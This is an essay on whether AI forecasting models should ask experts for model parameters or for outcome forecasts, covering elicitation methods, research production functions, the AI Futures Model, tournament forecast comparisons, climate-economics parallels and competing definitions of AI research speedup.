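# Asking AI experts for model parameters instead of forecasts

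## Parameters, outcomes and the experts who are asked for them

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting a person's judgment about an uncertain quantity, usually as a range or a probability distribution. People who build quantitative models of AI's future use it, formally or informally, to estimate numbers that nobody has observed. For example, a modeler might ask an AI researcher in what year AI will do all the coding at a leading laboratory, and how many times faster research would go if it did. The year is an outcome, so anyone can score the forecast once the event happens or a stated date passes without it. The speedup is a parameter, a number inside a model that governs how its inputs produce its outputs. Even a laboratory that had automated all its coding would have to estimate the speedup, because it would know how fast its research was going but not how fast it would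 have gone otherwise.

Forecasters have answered questions about both outcomes and parameters. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimate that AI will be speeding up coding by a factor of 20 when full coding automation arrives. Events will eventually test the dates, but it is much less clear what would test the speedup estimate.

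### What an answer looks like

The statistician Tony O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), describes a procedure for building a probability distribution from a few of an expert's quantiles, which are values that the quantity has a stated probability of falling below. The expert first gives a plausible range, with bounds chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The expert then gives the median, which the quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. A researcher who gives a median of 6 for some speedup, with quartiles of 3 and 15, thinks a value between 3 and 6 is exactly as likely as one above 15, and would accept an even bet that the true value lies between 3 and 15.

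Starting with the outer bounds guards against overconfidence. In studies where people gave intervals they were 95% sure of, as few as 65% of the intervals contained the true value. People also struggle to tell extreme quantiles apart. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses to imagine they were taxi drivers and give an upper bound on how long a trip to Heathrow would take. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for 95% confidence or near certainty. He therefore uses the plausible range only to widen the expert's thinking, and takes the distribution from the median and quartiles.

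### The clairvoyant test

None of this helps if two experts have different quantities in mind. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, addressed this problem in *Decision Analysis* (1988) with what he called the clarity test. A quantity is well defined if a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument, but has no judgment, could answer the question without first asking what it meant.

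The question about the year fails as it stands because the clairvoyant would need to know which laboratory counts as leading, and whether "all" still applies if one engineer fixes a script by hand once a month. A sentence or two can settle such points. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines its milestone, the Automated Coder, as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This definition is more precise, but it replaces an event with a preference, which a clairvoyant with no judgment could report only if the company actually faced the choice.

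The question about speed needs more changes. It should specify whether the laboratory is being compared with itself today or with the same laboratory in the same year without AI, and whether the comparison assumes the same computing power. It should also specify what the multiplier applies to, because some definitions of speedup apply it to the pace of the staff and others to progress as a whole. Even then, the clairvoyant cannot look up the answer, because future newspapers cover only what actually happened. One workable fix is to describe an experiment, such as two copies of one laboratory of which only one has AI, and to let the clairvoyant know how it would turn out.

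An exponent in a formula has a true value only to the extent that the formula is right. Health economists have a milder version of this problem. *Design of the experiments*, a supplement to a British study of elicitation in health care, distinguishes the unknown parameters of a statistical model from quantities that are or will become known, such as tomorrow's rainfall. One such parameter is the probability that a UK patient's wound heals within six months on a given treatment. Nobody expects to learn that probability with certainty, and the expert's own evidence for it is a sample, which may be biased.

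### A small model of research

Two inputs are enough to show what most of these parameters do. Let L be research labour, C the computing power available for experiments, and Y the research output per year, and set all three to 1 today. The simplest formula in common use is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = L^a × C^(1−a)

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much labour matters. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about a%. Thomas Kwa used a closely related formula in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a 2026 note from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Kwa put labour's share, which corresponds to a, between 0.12 and 0.35. With a in that range, the formula above implies that a tenfold increase in labour with fixed compute would raise output by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.2.

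Cobb-Douglas has one property that many modellers dislike. Enough of either input makes up for any shortage of the other, so unlimited labour gives unlimited research on a fixed stock of chips. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") removes that property at the price of one more parameter, ρ:

Y = (a × L^ρ + (1−a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers who are short of chips can get the same results by thinking harder about which experiments to run, the elasticity is high. If every idea needs a training run of a fixed size, the elasticity is close to zero, and new staff have to wait for machines. As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, output approaches a ceiling of (1−a)^(1/ρ) times C as labour grows without limit.

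With a at one half and compute fixed, research output relative to today comes out like this:

| ρ | Elasticity | Labour doubles | Labour rises tenfold | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no ceiling |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 102 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 4 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

All the negative values of ρ come from models in use, but in those models only −0.15 concerns labour and experiment compute. The other two describe how well one task substitutes for another. A manager who had watched a team double in size could not tell 1.41 from 1.40, or probably from 1.37, yet the corresponding ceilings range from 4 to infinity. Even rounding matters when ρ is near zero, since a ρ of −0.155 instead of −0.15 lowers the ceiling from about 102 to about 88.

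Modellers argue about this choice. When Kwa asked why the AI Futures Project had not simply used Cobb-Douglas, Lifland objected that infinite compute with constant labour would then give infinite progress, which he found implausible. Kwa replied in the METR note that this seemed less absurd to him, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the relevant years, too little for the choice to affect results much. A developer of the AI Futures Project's model answered that the second point fails in a model where coding becomes fully automated, because the supply of coding labour can then grow far more than compute.

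### The models that need such numbers

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to all of them. The median in its simulations is about three years. To produce this estimate, Davidson needed to know how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) the second level requires than the first. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, though he considered anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. He also needed a value for ρ, which sets how easily one input can replace another, and chose −0.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the mathematics, which is built around three constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions, one each for goods and services,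 hardware research and software research.

The research organisation Epoch AI built a model with more economics, *GATE* (2025). It links investment to effective compute, effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can perform, and automation to economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users can set many of the parameters that are hard to estimate, including how strongly AI and human work complement each other, the returns to research spending, the limit on hardware efficiency, and how much effective compute full automation requires.

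The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, produces dates for the Automated Coder and for later milestones up to superintelligence. It treats coding separately from research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It has 33 parameters by the METR note's count, compared with eight in Kwa's own model. Its developers say that only some of the values are grounded in empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kwa describes his eight values as "basically educated guesses", which he took from other models and from asking around.

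Much of the practice in this field amounts to "asking around". A formal elicitation in O'Hagan's style has a trained facilitator, a dossier of evidence and four to eight experts, but in AI modelling the person who builds the model often supplies the parameter values too. O'Hagan accepts this if the modeller takes as much care over the judgment as an outside expert would. When modellers do consult others, the groups can be small. For example, the AI Futures developers have checked their assumptions against a survey, with twelve responses, on how much research taste varies among researchers.

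### Four kinds of parameter, and what an expert has seen of each

A small panel can still be good, because its size matters less than whether its members have relevant experience to draw on. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for informed predictions about it. His example, by contrast, is something people can judge from experience. He imagines a colleague who has driven to the airport many times and says the drive could take 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it ever took longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that ended in a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Parameters in AI models fall into four kinds, according to how much experience of this sort an expert can recall when estimating them.

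Some parameters are counterfactuals about the present. The main one is current uplift, the productivity gain that AI already provides. Researchers work with AI every day and can remember, or briefly recreate, working without it, but their estimates still differ widely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put the present speedup of coding at 2 times. He had two other results to consider. A METR study had found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR itself thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff had a geometric mean of 4 times. Experimenters can narrow this range by taking the tools away from half the participants.

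Exponents such as a, and the elasticity, describe responses to changed inputs. Experts have seen inputs change through hiring rounds, budget cuts and new clusters of chips, but these changes are mostly modest and seldom come one at a time. A laboratory that doubles its staff, for example, usually buys more compute in the same year. Historical data can replace some of the expert's judgment. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson fitted a growth model to past figures and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research went with about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, though he called his estimate of spending growth shaky. Such data help estimate the slope near present conditions but, as the table above shows, are of very little use for estimating what happens far from them.

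The speedup at full automation is an effect under conditions that do not yet exist. No expert has worked in a fully automated laboratory, so none has direct experience against which to check an estimate. An expert can instead build an estimate from parts, such as which tasks would still wait for compute and how much copies of one AI would duplicate each other's work. Davidson offered a "wild guess" for a similar case, in which all cognitive tasks are automated and AI workers are unlimited, but there is no additional physical capital. He guessed that GDP would rise about sixfold and progress in hardware research about 100-fold.

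Uncertainty about such a number does not always affect a forecast much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses Kokotajlo's 20 in a very simple forecast, which assumes that the speedup minus one doubles every five months. Going from 2 to 20 then takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The full AI Futures Model derives this number instead of taking it as an input, and gets 32. Using 32 in the simple forecast would add less than four months. Disagreement about the present speedup affects the simple forecast far more than disagreement about the speedup in a laboratory that nobody has seen. Changing the present speedup from 2 to the low figure of 1.04, with the same doubling time, lengthens the wait to about 44 months.

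Limits are the hardest parameters to estimate from experience. Physics helps somewhat with the maximum hardware efficiency in *GATE*. For the ceiling on research output when coding labour is unlimited, experts have mostly seen curves that are still rising, so they have little evidence of where those curves will flatten. The AI Futures developers' 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 2 to 201. At the low end, a shortage of compute would hold research to twice its present pace however many coders the laboratory had. At the high end, compute would hardly constrain research until it was going about two hundred times as fast as it is now.

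## Choosing between a parameter question and an outcome question

The date an expert forecasts directly often differs from the date a model computes from the same expert's parameter values, so it matters whether a modeller asks for the forecast or the parameter values.

### The case for parameters

Asking for parameters shows where experts disagree. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Model gave June 2028 as the arrival date of the Automated Coder when run with Kokotajlo's median values, and November 2029 with Lifland's. Replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's update, Lifland traced nearly all of the gap to two inputs. The first was the doubling time of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. Kokotajlo said 4 months and Lifland 4.5, and using Lifland's figure moves Kokotajlo's date to October 2028. The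 second was the time horizon, at 80% success, that an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo said one year and Lifland 125 years. Changing that as well moves the date to December 2029, a month after Lifland's.

Lifland thinks they differ on the required time horizon partly because they disagree about how reliable the AI has to be, and partly because they count the time for a task differently when many people work on it in parallel. Two forecasters who exchanged only dates could argue for a long time without discovering these disagreements.

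A model with explicit parameters can also be used to answer what-if questions. Kokotajlo and Lifland differ on how quickly AI improves at research taste, and replacing Kokotajlo's value of 3.0 with Lifland's 2.1 lengthens the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The developers have since changed the model so it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

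Forecasters can use new data to update the parameter it bears on. After METR revised its time horizon measurements and tested newer models, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their doubling times from 5.5 months to the figures above. In the same AI Futures Project update, Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This second change was a judgment, not a measurement, but readers can see how much it affected his new date because it has its own parameter.

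### The case for outcomes

Experts can answer a question about an outcome without sharing a model. An expert who thinks the AI Futures Model is entirely wrong can still estimate when AI will do all the coding. But a question about the required time horizon assumes that some time horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project now counts this assumption among the "huge weaknesses" of its original method, since it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

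An expert answering an outcome question can also draw on knowledge for which the model has no parameter. After explaining the gap in terms of inputs, Lifland added that he and Kokotajlo also differed in "vibes". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. Such a vague feeling may reflect real experience, but it can affect the answer only if the question is about the outcome.

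The main advantage of an outcome question is that researchers can score the answers and compare how accurate different groups are. They can't do this with guesses at a parameter such as an elasticity of substitution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the near-term forecasts from a large 2022 tournament. It found that superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, were almost exactly as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields.

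### Ask only about what someone could observe

Specialists in elicitation have long advised asking experts about observable quantities. Roger Cooke, who developed the "classical model" of structured expert judgment, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, asks only about quantities that someone could at least in principle observe. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Lara Wolfson gave similar advice in a 1998 paper on their experience of elicitation, adding that the statistician should then work back from the expert's answers to the parameters.

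There are two good reasons for the rule. First, an expert's record on test questions is a better guide to their other answers if all the questions are of the same kind. Second, a parameter's meaning depends on a model, which the expert may not use. Two engineers can agree that about 5 of 100 pumps will fail next year but use different formulas, in which the "failure parameter" means different things. An analyst can compare their answers about pumps and then convert them into the parameters of either formula.

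Some decisions, however, depend on quantities that cannot be observed. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the use of AI in AI research needs to know how much slower progress would be under the restriction, which is a counterfactual. That quantity may still count as observable "in principle", in Cooke's sense, because one can imagine an experiment on two copies of one laboratory. The discount rate that a government should use to weigh costs today against benefits in a hundred years is not observable even in principle, because it depends partly on how much people ought to care about the future, which no experiment could measure. Yet the government cannot appraise a climate policy without a discount rate. If nobody asks experts for such a number, the modeller has to choose it alone.

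The rule therefore works better as a default than as a ban. If an observable quantity is close to the parameter, it makes sense to ask about that quantity instead, though judging whether it is close enough is the hard part.

### Two forecasts from the same people

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mentioned above, provides the fullest comparison of the two kinds of question in AI forecasting. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. The experts included specialists in AI, existential risk generally, and fields such as biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

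In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model that estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (loosely, AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). The model makes this estimate by extrapolating scaling laws, the regular relationships between training compute and a system's performance. It then uses trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to give the probability that such AI arrives by a given year. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Rose Hadshar worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to replace some of Epoch's inputs with forecasts from the XPT forecasting tournament and run the model again.

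Nobody had asked the forecasters for these inputs directly. They had forecast how much the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by 2024, 2030 and 2050, and how much more efficient training would become on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar worked out growth rates from their answers:

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
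| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude per year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

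Epoch's defaults extrapolate past trends, and Epoch did not present the results as its staff's overall view. Its ranges are 80% intervals and the forecasters' are closer to 90% intervals, but the two ranges for spending growth, which affected the results most, do not overlap.

The last row comes from a survey at the end of the tournament. The odds of transformative AI by 2070 (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) fall by a factor of about 3 when the superforecasters' inputs replace Epoch's. They fall by a further factor of 29 when the superforecasters' direct answer replaces the model's result. For the experts, the two factors are about 1.7 and 10. Most of the disagreement between Epoch's model and the forecasters therefore lies outside the inputs that Hadshar could compare. Differences in who answered do not explain it, because the model gives almost the same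 results (54% and 64%) with inputs from only those who completed the survey.

### Why the answers differ

The most obvious explanation is that the other inputs were still Epoch's. The tournament had no question on how much compute transformative AI would require, which is the input that links all the others to the event. Based on comments made during the tournament, Hadshar thought the forecasters would probably have rejected Epoch's assumptions. The requirement also matters more when growth is slow. At the superforecasters' rates for spending and algorithms, and ignoring cheaper hardware, a requirement ten times higher would delay transformative AI by roughly 4 to 9 years, compared with 1 to 3 years at Epoch's rates. A forecaster who thought Epoch's requirement was a thousand times too low could easily have expected no transformative AI before 2070. This could explain much of the gap, but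 we can't tell how much without the forecasters' own figures.

The definitions differ too. Epoch's model estimates when developers will have enough compute to train a transformative system. The survey counted AI as transformative only if inflation-adjusted world GDP in some year was more than 15% above its level in any earlier year. An AI system could do most human work without causing growth that fast, for instance if companies were slow to adopt it.

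Another question in the same survey roughly indicates how much this matters. It was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), described as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that causes a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and the experts gave it 25%. In log odds, switching from the growth definition to the AGI definition closes about 40% of the superforecasters' gap and a quarter of the experts'. It might close more if Epoch's threshold is easier to meet than the survey's definition of AGI.

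The model may also leave out obstacles. Regulation, war or a shortage of training data could prevent transformative AI even when developers can afford the compute. Suppose that the model's 53% is the chance of having enough compute by 2070, and that AGI cannot arrive without it. The superforecasters' 13% then implies that AGI would arrive in only about a quarter of the cases where the compute was available, and their 3.75% implies that growth above 15% would follow in only one case in 14. Those are strong doubts, though a person could hold them. The inputs already reflected some obstacles, since some teams had cited a shortage of text data as a reason to expect less spending on training. An obstacle can also be hard to distinguish from a high compute requirement. Someone who thinks that no amount of scaling will be enough could describe that belief as either.

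Finally, the forecasts were partly inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but only a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, although the survey defined the two as the same event and 2100 leaves 30 more years for it to happen. The experts gave 16% and 10%. They had also answered the question about growth by 2100 during the tournament itself, when the median among those who later took the survey was 16.9%. Asking the same people twice changed the answer by a factor of 1.7, so the decimals mean little. But these inconsistencies are far too small to account for factors of 10 and 29.

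Most of the gap therefore comes from the step from compute to transformation, which none of the forecasters' questions covered. It would have helped a great deal to also ask them how likely transformative AI is by 2070 if a developer can afford the amount of compute that Epoch's model requires.

### The same forecasts in an older model

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* makes the same kind of substitution in a model that Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy in 2020. The model estimates when someone will be able to afford the compute to train transformative AI. It bases the amount of compute needed on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the computation performed over the whole of evolution.

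The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra expected 2.5 years for both. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 1.6 years, compared with her 2 to 3.5. With their inputs, the model's probability for 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moves to around 2090. Cotra's own median was 2050 in 2020, and she brought it forward to 2040 in 2022.

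The model gives about 35% for 2070. This is closer to the superforecasters' direct answer of 3.75% than the Direct Approach's 53% is, but the model's odds are still 14 times as high as the superforecasters'. The direction of the gap therefore does not depend on one organisation's estimate of the compute requirement.

Some of the differences in inputs came from the tournament's questions. The forecasters predicted retail prices for chips, whereas Cotra allowed for large companies paying two to three times less. They also predicted efficiency on a single narrow task, where Cotra expects faster gains than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need. Hadshar tried correcting for the narrow task by lengthening the halving time by a factor of 1.7, which made little difference to the results. Still, asking only about observable quantities with clear scoring rules made the forecasts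 testable but also made them worse substitutes for the parameters.

Both comparisons are out of date. The forecasts were made before the release of ChatGPT, and the tournament's figure for spending in 2024 was already too low by 2023. A survey described in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) also found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

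### Correcting a model by judgment

Forecasters can also compare the two kinds of answer in their own work. When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, Lifland's parameter values gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his own forecast was mid-2032. He said the difference was mainly because the model might have mistakes or limitations that nobody had noticed, and because it did not account separately for a possible shortage of training data.

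Lifland had made a similar correction before. The group's previous model predicted a slightly more demanding milestone for December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. This is weak evidence for such corrections, because neither date has arrived and he is judging his old correction by his newer views.

Lifland's corrections go in different directions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) also gives his forecast for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median for this milestone is about 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. His two corrections put the milestones about three years closer together than the model does. Each accounts for something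 he thinks the model omits, which another modeller could try to add, so he is not simply adding a safety margin.

The spring 2026 update moved his forecast for the Automated Coder to mid 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he again pushed the model's date back, for the same two reasons. Kokotajlo's date stayed within a month of the model's, partly because three ways of estimating what an Automated Coder requires had given similar dates. A third member of the group thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

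That update also made the group's forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The group thinks this is more informative than guessing how much governments will do. But if a government does intervene, nobody will be able to score the forecasts properly, because their condition will not have been met. So adding a condition to an outcome question can make it as hard to test as a parameter question.

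### Two cases from climate economics

Climate economists face the same choice when they estimate the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. They commonly use integrated assessment models, which simulate the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, its effect on temperature and the resulting economic losses. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2016) argues that these models are poorly suited to the job. It points out that some of their inputs are arbitrary but can greatly affect the results, which is one reason the models' estimates differ so much.

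Pindyck instead surveyed experts about outcomes. He asked how likely climate change was to reduce GDP by various amounts, through any mechanism, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent an extreme loss. Dividing the value of the loss by the size of the emissions cut gives an average cost per ton. This avoids the models' arbitrary inputs, but only the question about GDP concerns an ordinary outcome. The question about emissions is a counterfactual, and answering it takes much the same judgment as estimating a parameter. The result also depends on which experts' answers are included. When Pindyck removed outliers and focused on the most confident experts, his estimate fell to $80 to $100 a ton, still well above the figures the US government was using.

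Howard and Sylvan (2016) had a similar complaint but reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that the US government's estimates relied mainly on the assumptions of a handful of climate economists, and proposed surveying the profession about the models' key inputs. Which remedy is better depends on what is wrong with the models. Better inputs will not help much if the equations linking temperature to damage are guesswork. If the equations are reasonable, a survey about inputs has the advantage of letting a government see the effect of changing one of them.

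Some model inputs are also outcomes, so experts can forecast them without breaking Cooke's rule. For example, in work on the social cost of carbon, one panel of ten experts forecast economic growth and another panel of ten forecast greenhouse gas emissions. Statisticians will eventually measure both.

The discount rate offers no such way out. Economists often calculate it with the simple Ramsey Rule:

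discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the pure rate of time preference, or how much less a benefit counts each year merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) asked experts for these components and for the discount rate they would recommend. An economist who puts δ at 1%, η at 1.5 and g at 2% would get a discount rate of 4% from the formula, but might recommend 2%.

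Most experts did not follow the formula when they recommended a rate. In an earlier version of the paper, Drupp and colleagues reported an average recommendation of 2.27%, with answers ranging from 0 to 10%. But more than three-quarters found the median recommendation of 2% acceptable. The experts agreed more about which rate a government could reasonably use than about how to arrive at it.

Some experts may have been inconsistent. Others may think the simple formula leaves out something important, such as uncertainty about future growth. Either way, a modeller who asked only for the components would have attributed to most of these experts a rate they did not recommend. The tournament comparisons had the same problem, but the gap there might come from an input that somebody else supplied. Drupp and colleagues ruled this out by asking for every component of the formula.

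### Matching the question to the purpose

The choice depends on what the modeller wants to do with the answer:

| Purpose | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Test how good an expert's forecasts are | Outcomes, including some that will be known soon |
| Include experts who reject the model | Outcomes |
| Find out why two forecasts differ | Parameters of a model that both forecasters accept |
| Estimate the effect of a policy | Parameters, or outcomes with and without the policy |
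| Update a forecast as new data arrive | Parameters that the data can help estimate |
| Check whether a model reflects an expert's views | Both, using the same definitions and covering every important input |
| Choose a value that no observation could settle | The parameter, its components and the overall result the expert would accept |

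## Defining a research speedup so that every expert answers the same question

A modeller who asks experts for a speedup has to say what it applies to. When a researcher at an AI company says that AI makes her team four times more productive, she may mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. She could also mean that the team would need four times as many people to do the same work without AI, or that the company's models are improving four times as fast. If the modeller uses the wrong meaning, the forecast date will be wrong even if the researcher's estimate is right.

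### Five meanings of "four times more productive"

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, defined four such quantities in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The table adds the overall progress multiplier, which is usually what forecasters ultimately need.

| Quantity | What the expert has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Serial labour speedup | How many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to do as well as it does with AI |
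| Parallel labour speedup | How many times more staff, with the same mix of skills but no AI, the company would need to do as well |
| Time saved on current work | How many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | The fraction of some unit of work, such as lines of code, that AI produces |
| Overall progress multiplier | The rate of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the rate without it, with the same computing power |

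The serial labour speedup covers the whole job, including meetings and thinking, so it can be much smaller than the speedup in coding. If an engineer spends half her day coding and becomes four times as fast at it, she finishes the same day's work only 1.6 times as fast.

Adding people helps less than speeding people up by the same factor. New staff have to coordinate with one another, and they can't run an experiment whose design depends on a result that hasn't come in. If quadrupling a company's staff helped only as much as doubling everyone's speed, two managers could agree completely about how much AI helped and still give different answers, with one saying 4 because they were thinking of staff and the other saying 2 because they were thinking of speed.

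The share of work done by AI is easy to count but hard to convert into a speedup. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. This doesn't imply that engineers, who now write less than a fifth of the code, are five times as productive. They spend time directing Claude and reviewing its code, part of their job was never coding, and some of the code would not exist if they had to write it by hand.

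### When people change what they work on

The time AI saves on current work depends partly on task choice, because people chose last week's tasks knowing that AI could help with them. Even so, time saved on current work seems the most natural thing to ask about, because people can remember last week.

In a May 2026 note, METR compared three ways of measuring uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could finish a typical day's work from before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they choose now would take without AI. Uplift in value compares what the person gets done in each case, allowing for the change of tasks. Under some assumptions,

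uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, so now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

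The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would take twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value is between these two figures, depending on how well pull requests substitute for documents. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.7.

The order holds because the engineer could have chosen differently. With AI, the engineer could do a third more of the old mix of tasks in eight hours, so the mix they choose instead must be worth at least that much. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in eight hours but preferred the old one, so the old mix must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new one. This limits the gain to 50%. Economists use the same argument about the cost of living, with prices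 in place of hours, and METR traces it to a 1924 result by Konüs.

The more AI changes how long tasks take relative to each other, the further apart the bounds are. In METR's second example, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, which AI cuts to one. With the same formula for value, the engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to four of each. The uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks, so three engineers with identical experience could truthfully report speedups of 1.7, 2.2 and 3.

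Cunningham's *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026) gives a more extreme case. He imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours, so that he seems to do 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day. If he had always spent about five minutes a day on literature reviews, the gain in value would be about 5% by a Cobb-Douglas formula, and the uplift on old tasks would be about 1%. He guesses that AI mostly speeds up things he would not otherwise do, which would make the gain in value even smaller.

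Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, use "Cadillac tasks" to mean tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would previously have taken him months, but he had been building almost none, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. With enough tasks like this, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

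A modeller might avoid the problem by asking for two simpler numbers, the share of time that people spend on tasks AI speeds up and the size of the speedup. The question then has to specify whether the share is measured before or after people start using AI. For a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of someone's time and substitute easily for other work (an elasticity of 2), Cunningham calculates that output rises by 40% if the 10% is measured before AI, but by only 9% if it is measured after. With an elasticity of 0.5, the figures are 12% and 26%. The timing makes no difference only when the elasticity is exactly 1.

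### What the inequality assumes

The result assumes that a person knows how much AI helps with each task and divides a fixed amount of time to get the most value. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. If extra work is worth less and less, the ratio of values can fall below the uplift on old tasks. In the first example, defining value as the square root of the earlier formula cuts the gain from 41% to 19%, well below the 33% uplift on old tasks.

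In this example, measuring value in hours avoids the difficulty, because under either formula the engineer would need 41% more time to do as well without AI as with it. The same measure applied to a whole company is Greenblatt's serial labour speedup, while his measure of time saved on current work corresponds to uplift on new tasks. So someone who answers a question about the serial speedup by imagining last week's work without AI will tend to give too high a number, even if they remember the week perfectly. For this reason, METR (2026) tried to separate "value" from "speed" in its survey of people who use AI tools.

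The order can also reverse when people misjudge how much AI helps. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and now writes two documents and seven pull requests a day. The uplift is 33% on old tasks but only 13% on new tasks, and the value of the day falls by 6%. METR mentions other complications. People may be using a tool in order to learn it, they may not be trying to maximise their productivity, and there is no single correct way to divide a day into tasks.

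Published estimates of speedup depend on how finely work is divided into tasks. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly use it for about 11% of the tasks, weighted by wages, in a standard list of what each occupation does, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the productivity estimate is probably too high, although the list describes work from before AI, which might make the estimate too low. Each entry on the list covers many smaller tasks, and people use Claude for the ones where it saves the most time, such as translating a single paragraph. The 80% saving on those tasks may not apply to everything a translator used to do.

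### Anthropic's figure of four

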